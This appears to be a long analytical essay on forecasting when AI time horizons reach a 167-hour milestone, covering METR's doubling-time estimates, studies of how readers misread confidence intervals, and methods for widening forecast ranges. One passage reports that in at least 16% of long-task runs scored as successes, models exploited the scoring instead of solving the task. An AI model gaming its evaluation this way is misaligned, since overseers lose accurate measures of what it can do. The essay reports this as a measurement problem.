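| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196.5 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR had not run the models from before 2023 on the enlarged suite, so the 196.5-day figure combines old estimates for those models with new ones for later models. It is well inside the 2025 interval. The two shorter fits are outside it, and the upper end of METR's interval for models since 2023, 161 days, is below the 2025 interval's lower end of 166. The 2025 interval was right about the average pace since 2019, which is what it described, but it would have failed as a forecast of the recent pace.

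Later figures have a similar pattern. According to the newsletter *AGI Progress Journal*, the doubling time for the full series was 183 days in February 2026, after METR added Claude Opus 4.6. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a doubling time of 129 days for models since 2023, with an interval from 104 to 158 days, after METR corrected its modelling mistake in March.

The success of the long-run interval is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 2026 fit includes the same early models as the 2025 one. A least-squares slope is a weighted average of the pace at each moment, and the weights are largest in the middle of the record and smallest at its ends. If models are evenly spread over the record, then

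weight of the last fraction f of the record = 3f² − 2f³

The last two years of a seven-year record make up 29% of the time but have only 20% of the weight in the fitted trend. If horizons had doubled every 207 days until the end of 2023 and twice as fast in 2024 and 2025, the fitted doubling time would have fallen only to 173 days, which is still inside the interval. A long-run interval can therefore pass this test even when the pace has doubled.

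### The size of the miss

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes. Doubling every 207 days from there gives 3.2 hours for 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. METR measured that model at about 12 hours, nearly four times as long. A doubling time of 166 days, the fastest in the 2025 interval, gives 4.2 hours, which is still below the 5.3-hour lower bound of METR's interval for Opus 4.6.

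The forecast misses by much less if it starts from OpenAI's o3, which came out seven weeks after Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a horizon of 121 minutes. Doubling every 207 days then gives 5.4 hours, which is less than half the estimate for Opus 4.6 but just inside its interval. o3 is probably the fairer starting point, because it was only slightly above the five-model line, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was well below it.

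Forecasters who knew that the trend might be speeding up also had trouble. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. She had raised her central guess above the long-run trend because the recent pace might be faster. To grow from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to 40 hours by the end of December, the horizon would have to double every 138 days. Two weeks after her forecast, METR estimated that it had been doubling every 131 days since 2023, which is slightly faster than that.

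After METR measured Opus 4.6, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. To reach that from Opus 4.5, the horizon would have to double every 95 days. But her original range may still prove more accurate than the revision. In November Naam reported an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd converted scores on a capability index into hours, so his estimate is much less reliable than a direct measurement.

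### Where METR's date range stands

Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon, the time horizon would reach 167 hours in about February 2027 with a doubling time of 89 days, in September 2027 with 131 days, and in July 2028 with 196.5 days. Only the July 2028 date falls within METR's 80% range of mid-2028 to mid-2030. The two earlier dates fit better with the faster 2024–2025 trend that Kwa and colleagues showed separately.

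For the main range to prove right, progress would have to become slower than its long-run average if Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours, with each of the remaining 3.8 doublings taking between 231 and 423 days. If the horizon was only 5.3 hours, each doubling would have to take between 176 and 323 days. The range, which begins in mid-2028, looks late, but newer data have not ruled it out.

A crossing would have been hard to confirm on METR's 2026 suite, which is unreliable above 16 hours and which METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes as nearly saturated. The last model METR measured on it was Claude Mythos Preview, in May. Naam puts that model's horizon at 4 hours for an 80% success rate. The horizon for a 50% success rate is usually 4 to 6 times as long, so it would be 16 to 24 hours, about three doublings short of the milestone.

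METR's November update introduced longer tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues still warn in its title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgement. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

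### Other trends that sped up

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has estimated how quickly the length of the cyber-security tasks that models can complete is growing. It first estimated that this length doubles every 8 months, or grows 2.8-fold in a year, and later that it doubles every 4.7 months, or grows 5.9-fold in a year. By May 2026, when the institute published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, two newer models were above both trends. If models are equally likely to land above or below a correct trend line, two in a row will land above it a quarter of the time, so two such models are strong evidence of a faster pace only if they are far above the line.

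In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its capabilities index had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year instead of 8. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the doubling time fell from about seven and a half months to four, much like the change in METR's data. This agreement only modestly supports a real acceleration, because both organisations test many of the same models.

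Epoch AI's December 2025 interval for the recent pace, 13 to 18 points a year, has held up so far. Its later estimate, which uses data up to September 2026, is 14 points. The two estimates use many of the same models, so this is a fairly easy test, but it suggests the pace of the best models did not change much during those nine months.

Anthropic seems to have sped up again. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of the index, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This can be true even if the overall frontier kept its pace, because a company that starts behind can improve faster than the leaders while it catches up. Naam thinks this explains much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record.

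The interval excludes a constant pace, but it depends on the period used for comparison. As Infobae notes, METR cautions that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

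The finding also relies on unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* accepts that public models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace before and after, but argues that the internal models contradict this. The difference matters for a milestone date because a jump worth one doubling brings the date forward by one doubling time, while a doubling of the pace halves the remaining wait.

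### How much of the acceleration is an artefact

METR's faster trends could partly reflect which tasks it chose, how few recent models it has measured, and where the fit begins.

Measured in doublings per year, the change of tasks explains about a third of the acceleration. The 2025 long-run estimate was 1.8 doublings per year. With the original tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was already 109 days, or 3.4 doublings per year, and the enlarged suite raises the pace to 4.1.

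Errors in the newest models' horizons are a more serious problem because they change the slope of the trend line. METR found that noise in the task lengths made little difference to 50% horizons for models before Opus 4.5. The table shows how the pace between an earlier model and Opus 4.6 changes if Opus 4.6's horizon is 5.1 to 5.6 hours, as METR got with private tasks and a noise correction, instead of 12 hours.

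| Starting model | Days per doubling if Opus 4.6 is at 12 hours | Days per doubling if it is at 5.1 to 5.6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023, 3.5 minutes) | 138 | 161 to 164 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025, 60 minutes) | 97 | 139 to 146 |
| o3 (April 2025, 121 minutes) | 115 | 200 to 218 |

The acceleration disappears with o3 as the starting point and the lower horizon for Opus 4.6, but that horizon relies on pessimistic choices and a very rough correction. Over the longer period since GPT-4, the pace is faster than the long-run trend in both columns, though only slightly with the lower horizon.

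Some successes on long tasks may also be false. Metavert cites a finding that in at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks over eight hours, the model had exploited the scoring instead of solving the task. Counting these runs as successes would inflate recent horizons the most. METR has people review suspicious runs and rescore them, so its published horizons may already exclude some of these false successes.

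Short fitting periods make the estimates unstable. *AGI Progress Journal* calculated its own doubling times in February 2026 and got 100 days for record-setting models since 2024, but 45.5 days for the last six months. Few people would expect the faster pace to last. Choosing the start date after looking at the data is also risky, because someone who tries enough dates will probably find one after which progress looks faster.

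The flat stretch in task difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes can't explain much of the acceleration in METR's published figures, even though the best models crossed most of it in 2024. METR's fitting method assumes that difficulty rises steadily, which smooths over the flat stretch. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them into task lengths, and rescaled them to match METR's chart, the result was almost identical to METR's horizons (R² = 0.996).

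Errors in the human task times don't seem to explain it either. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for failed human attempts, small numbers of attempts and tasks that no human completed. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, METR would have underestimated how long those tasks take an ordinary professional. Correcting this would raise the newest models' horizons the most and make the recent trend steeper, which is the opposite of what the noise correction does.

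Naam objects that progress is fast only on benchmark tasks. He bases this on horizons at 80% success, which he puts at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The success rates that OpenAI published for longer tasks suggest otherwise. They rose by 22 or 23 percentage points from March to October 2026. In both months, doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate by 10 or 11 points, so the improvement was worth about two doublings of task length in seven months, or one every three and a half months.

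This is a rough calculation from four numbers, and part of the improvement could come from a change in the work researchers delegate. Success rates varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that runs finished models. Still, these figures give little reason to think METR's recent pace is found only on benchmarks.

Progress since 2024 has therefore probably been faster than the long-run trend, but how much faster is much less certain. A doubling time of 89 days depends heavily on the newest models and a favourable start date, and most of the corrections METR tested would lengthen it.

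### What one or two misses can show

A 95% interval should miss one time in twenty, so a single miss doesn't prove that the interval was too narrow, but it can be strong evidence. Suppose a forecaster considers two hypotheses equally likely, that trend intervals used as forecasts contain the outcome 95% of the time and that they contain it only 50% of the time. A miss is ten times as likely under the second hypothesis (50% against 5%), so after one miss the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of that hypothesis. A hit is only 1.9 times as likely under the first hypothesis, so it changes the odds much less.

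Two independent misses would raise the odds to 100 to 1, but the misses described here are far from independent. METR, the UK AI Security Institute and Epoch AI test models from the same few companies, and a single cause, such as the arrival of reasoning models, could have sped up all three trends. If one cause produced every miss, they count as one miss and the odds remain 10 to 1. People are also more likely to write about a trend that has broken than one that has continued, which makes misses look more common than they are.

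Measuring the true coverage would take far more cases. If it is near 95%, estimating it to within 5 percentage points takes about 73 independent tests. Forecasts of AI progress don't yet provide that many independent tests, since most of them cover the same few years.

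## How readers misread the intervals

Readers can misread even a correctly calculated interval. In the five-model example, the line reaches 167 hours in late December 2027, with a 95% confidence interval of about eight months either way. Some readers will think the interval shows when an actual model will first score 167 hours, although it covers only the date the line reaches that level. Others will forget that it assumes a steady exponential trend. Many will also think this range has a 95% chance of being right, although the 95% is the long-run success rate of the method that produced it.

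Experiments show that people often mistake the confidence interval around a fitted line or an average for the range of individual outcomes, and surveys show that many people misunderstand what the 95% means. All of this research concerns regressions and treatment effects rather than AI timelines, and it provides much less evidence on whether readers forget the assumption behind a forecast.

### Mistaking the line for the outcomes

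Soyer and Hogarth (2010), in *Econometrics and decision making*, asked 257 academic economists to work out probabilities from regression results. Some of them saw a standard table for a line fitted to 1,000 observations, in which each extra unit of X raised a payoff Y by 1.001 units on average. The 95% confidence interval for that slope was narrow, from 0.936 to 1.067, but the line accounted for only half of the variation in Y. The economists could calculate from the table that individual payoffs scattered around the line with a standard deviation of 29.

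One question was how large X must be for someone to have a 95% chance of a positive payoff. In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie above the point 1.645 standard deviations below the average. The standard deviation here was 29, so the average payoff given by the line must be at least 1.645 × 29, or about 48, which requires an X of about 47. But 72% of the economists answered below 10.

Another question asked for the chance that someone with an X of 1 gets a payoff above 0.936. The correct answer is 51%, because the fitted line is only slightly above 0.936 there and individual payoffs scatter around it by far more than that gap. But 60% of the economists put the chance above 80%. The lower end of the slope's confidence interval is also 0.936, and they seem to have treated uncertainty about the slope as the only uncertainty.

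A separate group saw a table from noisier data, with a standard deviation of 51. A 95% chance of a positive payoff now required an X of about 82 instead of 47, but 67% of the group still answered below 10. Economists who often used regression did no better than the rest. Only 51% of econometricians answered correctly, though that was better than the 35% of everyone who saw a table.

Only 9% of the economists whom Soyer and Hogarth contacted completed the survey, so these percentages may not hold for the whole profession. The experiment also used 1,000 observations, which makes the mistake about as large as it can be. In the comparable case for the five-model line, a new model on 5 February 2026 had a 91% chance of landing above the lower end of the line's confidence interval. With 500 models in the fit, the chance would have been only about 55%, because the line's interval would have been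 much narrower.

Laypeople make a similar mistake. In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman asked online participants to imagine a boulder-sliding contest with a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars". Participants could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average instead of 100. Individual slides had a standard deviation of 15.3 metres, so the special boulder raised the chance of winning only from 50% to 57%. Renting it was worth 17.5 Ice Dollars to someone who wanted only to maximise average winnings.

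After excluding people who failed an attention check, Hofman and colleagues had 1,743 participants in their first experiment. Some saw 95% confidence intervals for each boulder's average distance, and others saw 95% prediction intervals for single slides. When the caption described only the interval in the chart, people who saw confidence intervals offered 80 Ice Dollars on average and put their chance of winning at 86%. Those who saw prediction intervals offered 50 and put their chance at 67%.

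Both groups offered far too much, but no real money was at stake, and some people may have just wanted to win. The difference between the groups is better evidence, because participants were randomly assigned to the charts. In a second experiment, participants also drew the distances they expected from 100 slides. The true standard deviation was 15.3 metres. For the small effect, people who saw confidence intervals drew distributions with a standard deviation of about 11 metres on average, while those who saw prediction intervals drew about 17.5 metres.

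Experts misread intervals too. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues ran three preregistered, randomised experiments with medical professionals, professional data scientists and tenure-track faculty. Participants saw the same scientific findings with only the uncertainty of the estimate, only the variability of outcomes, or both. Those who saw only the uncertainty of the estimate significantly overestimated treatment effects.

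### Displays that reduce the error

The second boulder experiment, with 1,830 participants, compared four displays. One kept the confidence intervals but stretched the axis to cover the full spread of individual slides. Another was an animation that showed one random slide per boulder in each frame. The table gives the results for the same small effect as before.

| Display | Average offer (Ice Dollars) | Excess over 17.5 | Reduction in excess |
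|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence intervals | 88 | 70.5 | |
| Confidence intervals on a stretched axis | 70 | 52.5 | 26% |
| Prediction intervals | 52 | 34.5 | 51% |
| Animated random slides | 49 | 31.5 | 55% |

Prediction intervals and animation also made people more sensitive to the size of the effect. When the special boulder's true chance of winning was 76% instead of 57%, the average estimate rose by 10 percentage points with either display, but by only 3 with ordinary confidence intervals. One reason is that many people who saw confidence intervals already thought victory was almost certain even with the weaker boulder.

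Animation may add little for a milestone date, because a date is a single quantity. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) found in an experiment that animated draws led to much more accurate judgements when people compared two or three quantities (*Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*). For most questions about a single quantity, error bars worked about as well.

Explaining the missing uncertainty in words helps less than drawing it. In the first boulder experiment, some participants got captions that described both kinds of interval. With this longer caption, people who saw confidence intervals offered 72 Ice Dollars instead of 80, still far more than the 50 offered by people who saw prediction intervals with a matching caption. The longer caption had more effect on estimates of the chance of winning, substantially narrowing the gap between the two charts.

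Soyer and Hogarth found something similar with economists. The table shows how many of them answered below 10 when asked what value of X would give a 95% chance of a positive payoff.

| What the economists saw | Scatter of 29 (correct answer: about 47) | Scatter of 51 (correct answer: about 82) |
|---|---|---|
| Regression table | 72% | 67% |
| Regression table, scatter plot and size of the scatter | 61% | 41% |
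| Scatter plot only | 3% | 7% |

Many of the economists who saw only the plot complained that they couldn't answer without the coefficients. But they were far more accurate than those who also saw a table, and they finished in about 6 minutes on average instead of 11. The economists with the table seem to have relied on its numbers and paid little attention to the plot.

METR's main chart shows each model as a point, so readers can see how far models scatter around the trend. But the shaded band around the line is a 95% confidence interval from the bootstrap that resamples tasks, and the bars on individual models are 95% intervals for each model's own horizon, so neither is a prediction interval for the next model.

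Readers can't tell from the look of a bar or band which kind of uncertainty it shows. Hofman and colleagues cite a review of articles published in *Nature Methods* in 2012, in which 49% of error bars showed standard errors, which shrink as data accumulate, and 42% showed standard deviations, which don't. A forecaster who wants to show where new models are likely to land should draw and label that range. Zhang and colleagues found that showing both kinds of uncertainty made experts' judgements more accurate and, on average, left their other impressions of the results unchanged, so there is little sign that showing both makes an author less credible.

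### Reading the 95% as a probability

Many scientists can't explain what the 95% in a 95% confidence interval means. In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues told 120 psychology researchers, 34 master's students and 442 first-year students about a fictional professor who reports a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.4. They asked which of six statements followed from this result, although none did by the textbook definition.

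The researchers accepted 3.45 of the six statements on average, almost the same as the 3.51 accepted by first-year students who had never studied statistical inference. Only 3% of the researchers rejected all six, and 59% accepted the statement that the true mean has a 95% probability of lying between 0.1 and 0.4.

Psychologists have disputed how much these figures prove. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, argue that confidence intervals have two interpretations, so accepting some of the statements doesn't show a misunderstanding. They also suspect that the questionnaire's design produced part of the result. It contained no correct statement, so a respondent who expected at least one to be true was bound to make mistakes.

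*Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, a reply to a different critique, notes that 58% of the researchers also accepted the statement that if the experiment were repeated over and over, the true mean would fall between 0.1 and 0.4 in 95% of cases. That statement is hard to defend on any interpretation, because the true mean is fixed and can't move in and out of the range. The reply also notes that 151 non-students gave 37 different combinations of answers out of a possible 64. If they had shared a coherent alternative interpretation, their answers would probably have been more alike. The exact error rates are debatable, but researchers do seem to be confused about what the intervals mean.

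Other surveys have also found that people often misread confidence intervals. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies. About 12 of them tested how people interpret confidence intervals, with more than 5,700 participants in total. Among American medical residents and nursing faculty, between 12% and 46% answered such questions correctly.

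Treating the 95% as a probability may do little harm if the reader has no other information. A Bayesian analysis that starts from suitably vague assumptions often produces the same range, and its 95% is a probability. The reading becomes misleading when the reader knows something else relevant. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2019 was 166 to 240 days, and its later interval for models since 2023 was 107 to 161 days. Each interval describes only the average pace over its own period. A reader who gave each one a 95% chance of containing today's doubling time would be assigning a total probability of 190% to two ranges that don't overlap.

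People also expect too much agreement between an interval and later estimates. Lytsy and colleagues describe two studies with about 740 researchers, many of whom believed that a 95% interval would contain about 95% of the averages found in repeat experiments. The true figure is about 83%, because the repeat has its own random error. If both estimates have the same standard error, then

standard error of the difference = √2 × standard error of each

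If METR measured the same models on an entirely new but equally good set of tasks, the new doubling time would fall outside the old 95% interval about one time in six, even if neither analysis contained a mistake. The old interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, but the difference between the two estimates has a standard error about 1.41 times as large. The interval therefore extends only 1.39 standard errors of the difference, and a normal variable stays within that distance of its mean 83% of the time.

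### When the condition drops out

None of these experiments tests whether readers notice that an interval depends on an assumption. Soyer and Hogarth told the economists to assume that the fitted model was a very good approximation of reality, and the boulder players had no reason to doubt the distances they saw. None of the 55 studies that Lytsy and colleagues reviewed tested readers of AI forecasts. Their review also left out studies of laypeople, who make up much of the audience for charts of AI progress.

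When forecasting a date, forgetting that the interval assumes the right curve usually causes a larger error than ignoring the scatter of new models. In the five-model example, allowing for that scatter adds only about two months to each side of the range, while a different curve that fits the same models can move the date outside the range.

METR's strongest caveat, that most of the uncertainty comes from sources its range leaves out, is in a chart caption. In the caption experiment, a caption that put numbers on the missing uncertainty lowered the boulder players' offers from 80 to 72. METR's caption gives no such number, so it may well influence readers less, although a boulder contest is very different from an AI forecast.

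Even METR's own publications do not always include every caveat on its forecast. The paper's summary gives the range and its conditions, but the abstract omits the range and says only that AI will be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years if the trend is extended and the results carry over.

In METR's January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, Thomas Kwa reduces the forecast further to a single year, 2030, which he describes as a linear extrapolation. Anyone who repeated that year without calling it an extrapolation would be giving an unconditional date. Each of these shorter versions is reasonable in context, and Kwa's readers had just read a long list of the measure's limitations. Still, a forecast can lose its range and most of its conditions in this way before any journalist reports it.

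Journalists sometimes keep the caveats. Infobae's report on Anthropic's faster progress included both the range METR gave and METR's warning about the comparison period. A few cases can't show how often journalists do this.

Hoekstra (2016), in *Risk as an Explanatory Factor for Researchers' Inferential Interpretations*, suggests why the conditions attached to an interval disappear. Admitting uncertainty makes a paper harder to read and arguably less convincing, while overstating certainty carries little risk because so many colleagues do the same. Hoekstra doesn't test this argument, which concerns incentives in academic psychology. It doesn't fit METR's paper very well, since that paper states its conditions openly, but people who pass on a forecast face similar incentives and have less space to include the conditions.

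### Too much precision and too little

Kwa wrote the January note partly because he thought many people overstated the precision of METR's measurements. He stressed that METR meant its error bars to be taken seriously, and that he had no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

He also saw little point in asking whether a new model falls just behind the best earlier one or beats it by 10% or 20%. A 20% lead is about a quarter of a doubling, while the standard error of a typical model's horizon is about half a doubling. Ordinary choices of method matter as much as that lead. According to Kwa, averaging people's times with the arithmetic instead of the geometric mean would have made the task lengths about 25% longer on average.

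Some critics of METR's chart make the opposite mistake and assume that the wide bars on individual models rule out any conclusion about the trend. Others complain that a new model's interval overlaps with that of a clearly weaker predecessor, as if METR therefore couldn't tell the two apart.

Overlap between confidence intervals is a poor test of whether two models differ. Suppose two horizons each have a standard error of half a doubling. Their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when one horizon is 3.9 times as long as the other. But if the errors are independent, a ratio of 2.6 is already statistically significant, because two errors are rarely both extreme and in opposite directions. If the models share half of their error variance, which is plausible when they attempt the same tasks, a ratio of 2 is enough. Hofman and colleagues cite a study in which most of the researchers, who came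 from psychology, neuroscience and medicine, didn't understand how overlap relates to statistical significance.

Wide bars also change a slope much less when the models are far apart. Kwa gives the example of GPT-2, whose horizon could be half a second or three seconds without changing the trend much. The table shows a harsher test of the doubling time between two models, in which both horizons are wrong by a factor of two in opposite directions.

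| Pair of models | Doubling time from the measured horizons | Doubling time if both are wrong by a factor of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to o3 (February 2019 to April 2025) | 193 days | 165 or 233 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (February to November 2025) | 113 days | 62 or 658 days |

Even with these errors, six years of data put the doubling time between five and a half and eight months, but nine months of data leave it almost unknown. The critics are therefore wrong about the long-run trend but largely right about the pace within a single year. Kwa is also cautious about the pace within a year, and passes on a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that errors in the estimated lengths of long tasks could make METR misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

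## From an interval on the trend to a forecast of the date

Someone planning for a 167-hour time horizon needs a range that also allows for a different pace, a bend in the curve or a change nobody has seen before. Forecasters can widen a trend interval by averaging over several scenarios, letting the pace change during the forecast, measuring how wrong past forecasts were, or asking people for their probabilities. Each approach needs information that the record of AI progress only partly provides.

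### Averaging over several paces

METR's January 2026 fits gave a different doubling time for each period they covered. From Claude Opus 4.5's release in November 2025, the time horizon would take 1.2 years to reach 167 hours at the pace since 2024, 1.8 years at the pace since 2023, and 2.7 years at the pace since 2019.

Suppose that a forecaster considers these three paces equally likely, and that the date has a standard deviation of 0.25 years within each. Both assumptions are arbitrary and only serve to show the method. The law of total variance combines them:

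total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between scenario means

Var(T) = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

Here T is the waiting time, wᵢ is the weight on scenario i, μᵢ and σᵢ are its mean and standard deviation, and μ is the overall mean, which is 1.9 years. The variance within each scenario is 0.25², or 0.0625. The variance between them is (0.7² + 0.1² + 0.8²) ÷ 3, or 0.38. The total is 0.4425, which gives a standard deviation of 0.67 years.

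About 86% of the variance comes from not knowing which pace will hold. Knowing the date exactly within each scenario would only reduce the standard deviation from 0.67 to 0.62 years.

The middle pace alone gives an 80% range from May 2027 to January 2028, which is eight months wide. If the three paces are equally likely, the date has only a 31% chance of falling in that range. The combined distribution gives an 80% range from December 2026 to September 2028, which is 21 months wide.

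The weights can affect the forecast as much as the paces do. The table shows how the forecast changes with the weights, and when the forecaster adds a plateau below 167 hours.

| Weights on the paces since 2024, 2023 and 2019 | Median date | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | September 2027 | December 2026 to September 2028 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | April 2027 | November 2026 to March 2028 |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | May 2028 | April 2027 to November 2028 |
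| 30% each, with 10% on a plateau | October 2027 | December 2026 to no upper limit |

A 10% chance that the trend plateaus before reaching the milestone delays the median date by only five weeks, but it leaves the 80% range with no upper end. The upper end is the date by which the milestone has a 90% chance of having arrived, and with a 10% chance that it never arrives, the probability stays below 90% at every date. The chance that the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2028 rises from 2% to 12%.

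With the plateau, the forecast date also has no mean or variance, because one of the possible dates is "never". The formula above therefore no longer applies. A forecaster can still give the probability that the milestone arrives by a particular date, or the mean date assuming it does arrive.

### What averaging did for oil and the space shuttle

The general method comes from statistics. Draper's *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (1995) separates a model into its structure, such as the shape of a curve, and its parameters. Analysts usually search the data for the best structure and then calculate as if they had known it all along. In the terms used above, they set the variance between scenarios to zero.

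In the discussion printed with the paper, the statistician David Spiegelhalter describes a health authority's straight-line projection of gonorrhoea rates for 1995. The projection's central estimate was about −12 cases per 100,000 people, with a range from −28 to 3. He notes that the calculation may have been flawless given the model.

Draper's main example is a forecast of oil prices. In 1980 a working group of 43 economists and energy experts at Stanford ran ten economic models under 12 scenarios for factors such as demand and OPEC's production. Under the group's reference scenario, the models predicted an average price of $39 a barrel for 1986, and the differences between them implied a 90% range from $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. By one estimate, governments and companies had invested $500 billion based on such forecasts.

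Draper gave each scenario a weight, with 32% on the reference scenario, and added a random error for each model's own forecast. The 90% range widened to $20–92. The variance of 895 had three parts:

- 354 from differences between scenarios
- 363 from differences between models under the same scenario
- 178 from random error within each model and scenario

The original range reflected only the 363, or about 40% of the total. But the wider range also missed the actual price of $13. Draper's distribution gave a price below $14 only a 1% chance, though he says that $13 was "by no means out of the question". Averaging over scenarios helps much less when none of them resembles what happens, and here the average forecast in even the cheapest scenario was $29.

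Draper's other example is closer to extending an AI trend. The night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in 1986, engineers had data on damage to rubber seals from 23 flights, all at 53°F or warmer, but the forecast for the launch was 31°F. Draper compared six model structures, five of which let the risk of damage depend on temperature. Those five fitted the flight data almost equally well but gave quite different risks at 31°F, much as Moss's curves give similar values for past AI models and different values for future ones.

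The six structures started with equal weights. The data cut the probability of "no temperature effect" from 17% to 0.5% but left three of the other structures at 28–30% each. Averaging over all six more than doubled the variance of the estimated launch risk compared with the standard model, but hardly changed the estimate itself.

Draper recommends adding a structure if it is plausible given the data and would lead to a noticeably different forecast. By that test, a forecast of AI time horizons should include the possibility that the trend bends up or down, but adding a third, slightly different exponential would add little.

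Possibilities nobody has thought of are much harder to allow for. A structure given a probability of zero at the start keeps it whatever the data show, so a forecaster might reserve some weight for "other". Draper concludes that the problem of how much weight to reserve, and where to put it, has no solution. His example is a forecaster trying to allow for something like the 1973 oil embargo several years beforehand.

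### Letting the pace change during the forecast

In the example, each of the three paces stays constant until the milestone. A forecaster can instead start from one pace and let it change along the way, based on how often and how much the pace has changed in the past.

*Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2004) presents a method for forecasting economic data when new breaks may occur. The model divides a series into periods, each with its own parameters, and treats those parameters as draws from a common distribution. It estimates the probability of a new break from the lengths of past periods, and uses the common distribution to estimate what parameters might follow. The forecast averages over futures with no break, one break and several, weighted by their probabilities.

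A model that allows for future breaks was tested on the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills. Monthly data from 1947 to 1997 contained six breaks. The model's forecasts for the next five years had a typical error of 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.00 to 2.06 for three methods that ignored future breaks. When rates fell sharply after 2000, most of the actual values fell in the extreme tails of the forecast that allowed for no further breaks, while none fell in the extreme tails of the forecast that allowed for them.

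This evidence is encouraging but limited. All the forecasts started from the same month and concerned the same interest rate, so the comparison depends heavily on a single fall in rates. The model was also estimated from data with six breaks, whereas METR's seven-year record contains perhaps one, around 2024.

If breaks arrive at random at a constant rate λ, then

chance of at least one break in t years = 1 − e^(−λt)

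With one break in seven years, λ is estimated at 1/7 a year, and the chance of another break during the 1.8 years of the middle scenario is 23%. Astral Codex Ten's rule of thumb gives a similar 22% for two years. But a rate estimated from a single event is very uncertain. The exact 95% interval for λ runs from 0.004 to 0.8 breaks a year, so the chance of a break within 1.8 years could be from under 1% to 76%.

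The size of the change is even harder to estimate. Suppose at most one break occurs, and it is equally likely to double or halve the pace. At a rate of 1/7 a year, the standard deviation of the date in the middle scenario rises from 0.25 to about 0.47 years. Break models matter most for distant milestones, because the extra variance grows roughly with the cube of the distance to the milestone. A longer wait allows more time for a break and leaves more progress for it to speed up or slow down.

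Past breaks may also be a poor guide to future ones, because nothing in the record resembles a period in which AI systems do most AI research. For *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record) what effects an acceleration of AI research would have.

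If the trend has a break in the past, a forecaster must also decide how much of the older data to keep. In *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) show that it can be best to include some data from before the break. The older data bias the estimate towards the old pace, but they also make it less noisy.

A simplified case shows the trade-off. Suppose that the forecaster knows the old pace exactly, that the new pace differs from it by d, and that the estimate of the new pace has a standard error of s. The weight on the new estimate that minimises the expected squared error is

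weight = d² ÷ (d² + s²)

When the change in pace is as large as the error in measuring it, the best forecast lies halfway between the old pace and the new estimate, and when the change is smaller, it lies nearer the old pace. This is a reason not to rely entirely on METR's 89-day doubling time, which is based only on models since 2024. However, the forecaster also has to estimate the size of the change, d, from the same few models.

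### Taking the width from past errors

Forecasters can set the range without choosing scenarios by checking how much earlier forecasts missed by when they were made equally far ahead. If forecasts made two years ahead have usually missed by a year or less, the next one should have a range of about a year either way, whatever caused the misses.

Chatfield (1993) notes in *Calculating Interval Forecasts* that intervals calculated from a model tend to contain fewer future observations than they should. *Prediction intervals too narrow*, a 2014 post on the forecasting blog Hyndsight, reports that in its author's own research, 95% intervals from one common family of models contained only 71% to 87% of later values.

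Chatfield's later survey, *Prediction Intervals*, lists the likely reasons. The errors may not follow a normal distribution, the parameters are only estimates, and a forecast may depend on forecasts of other quantities. The analyst may also have chosen the wrong model, or the process may change.

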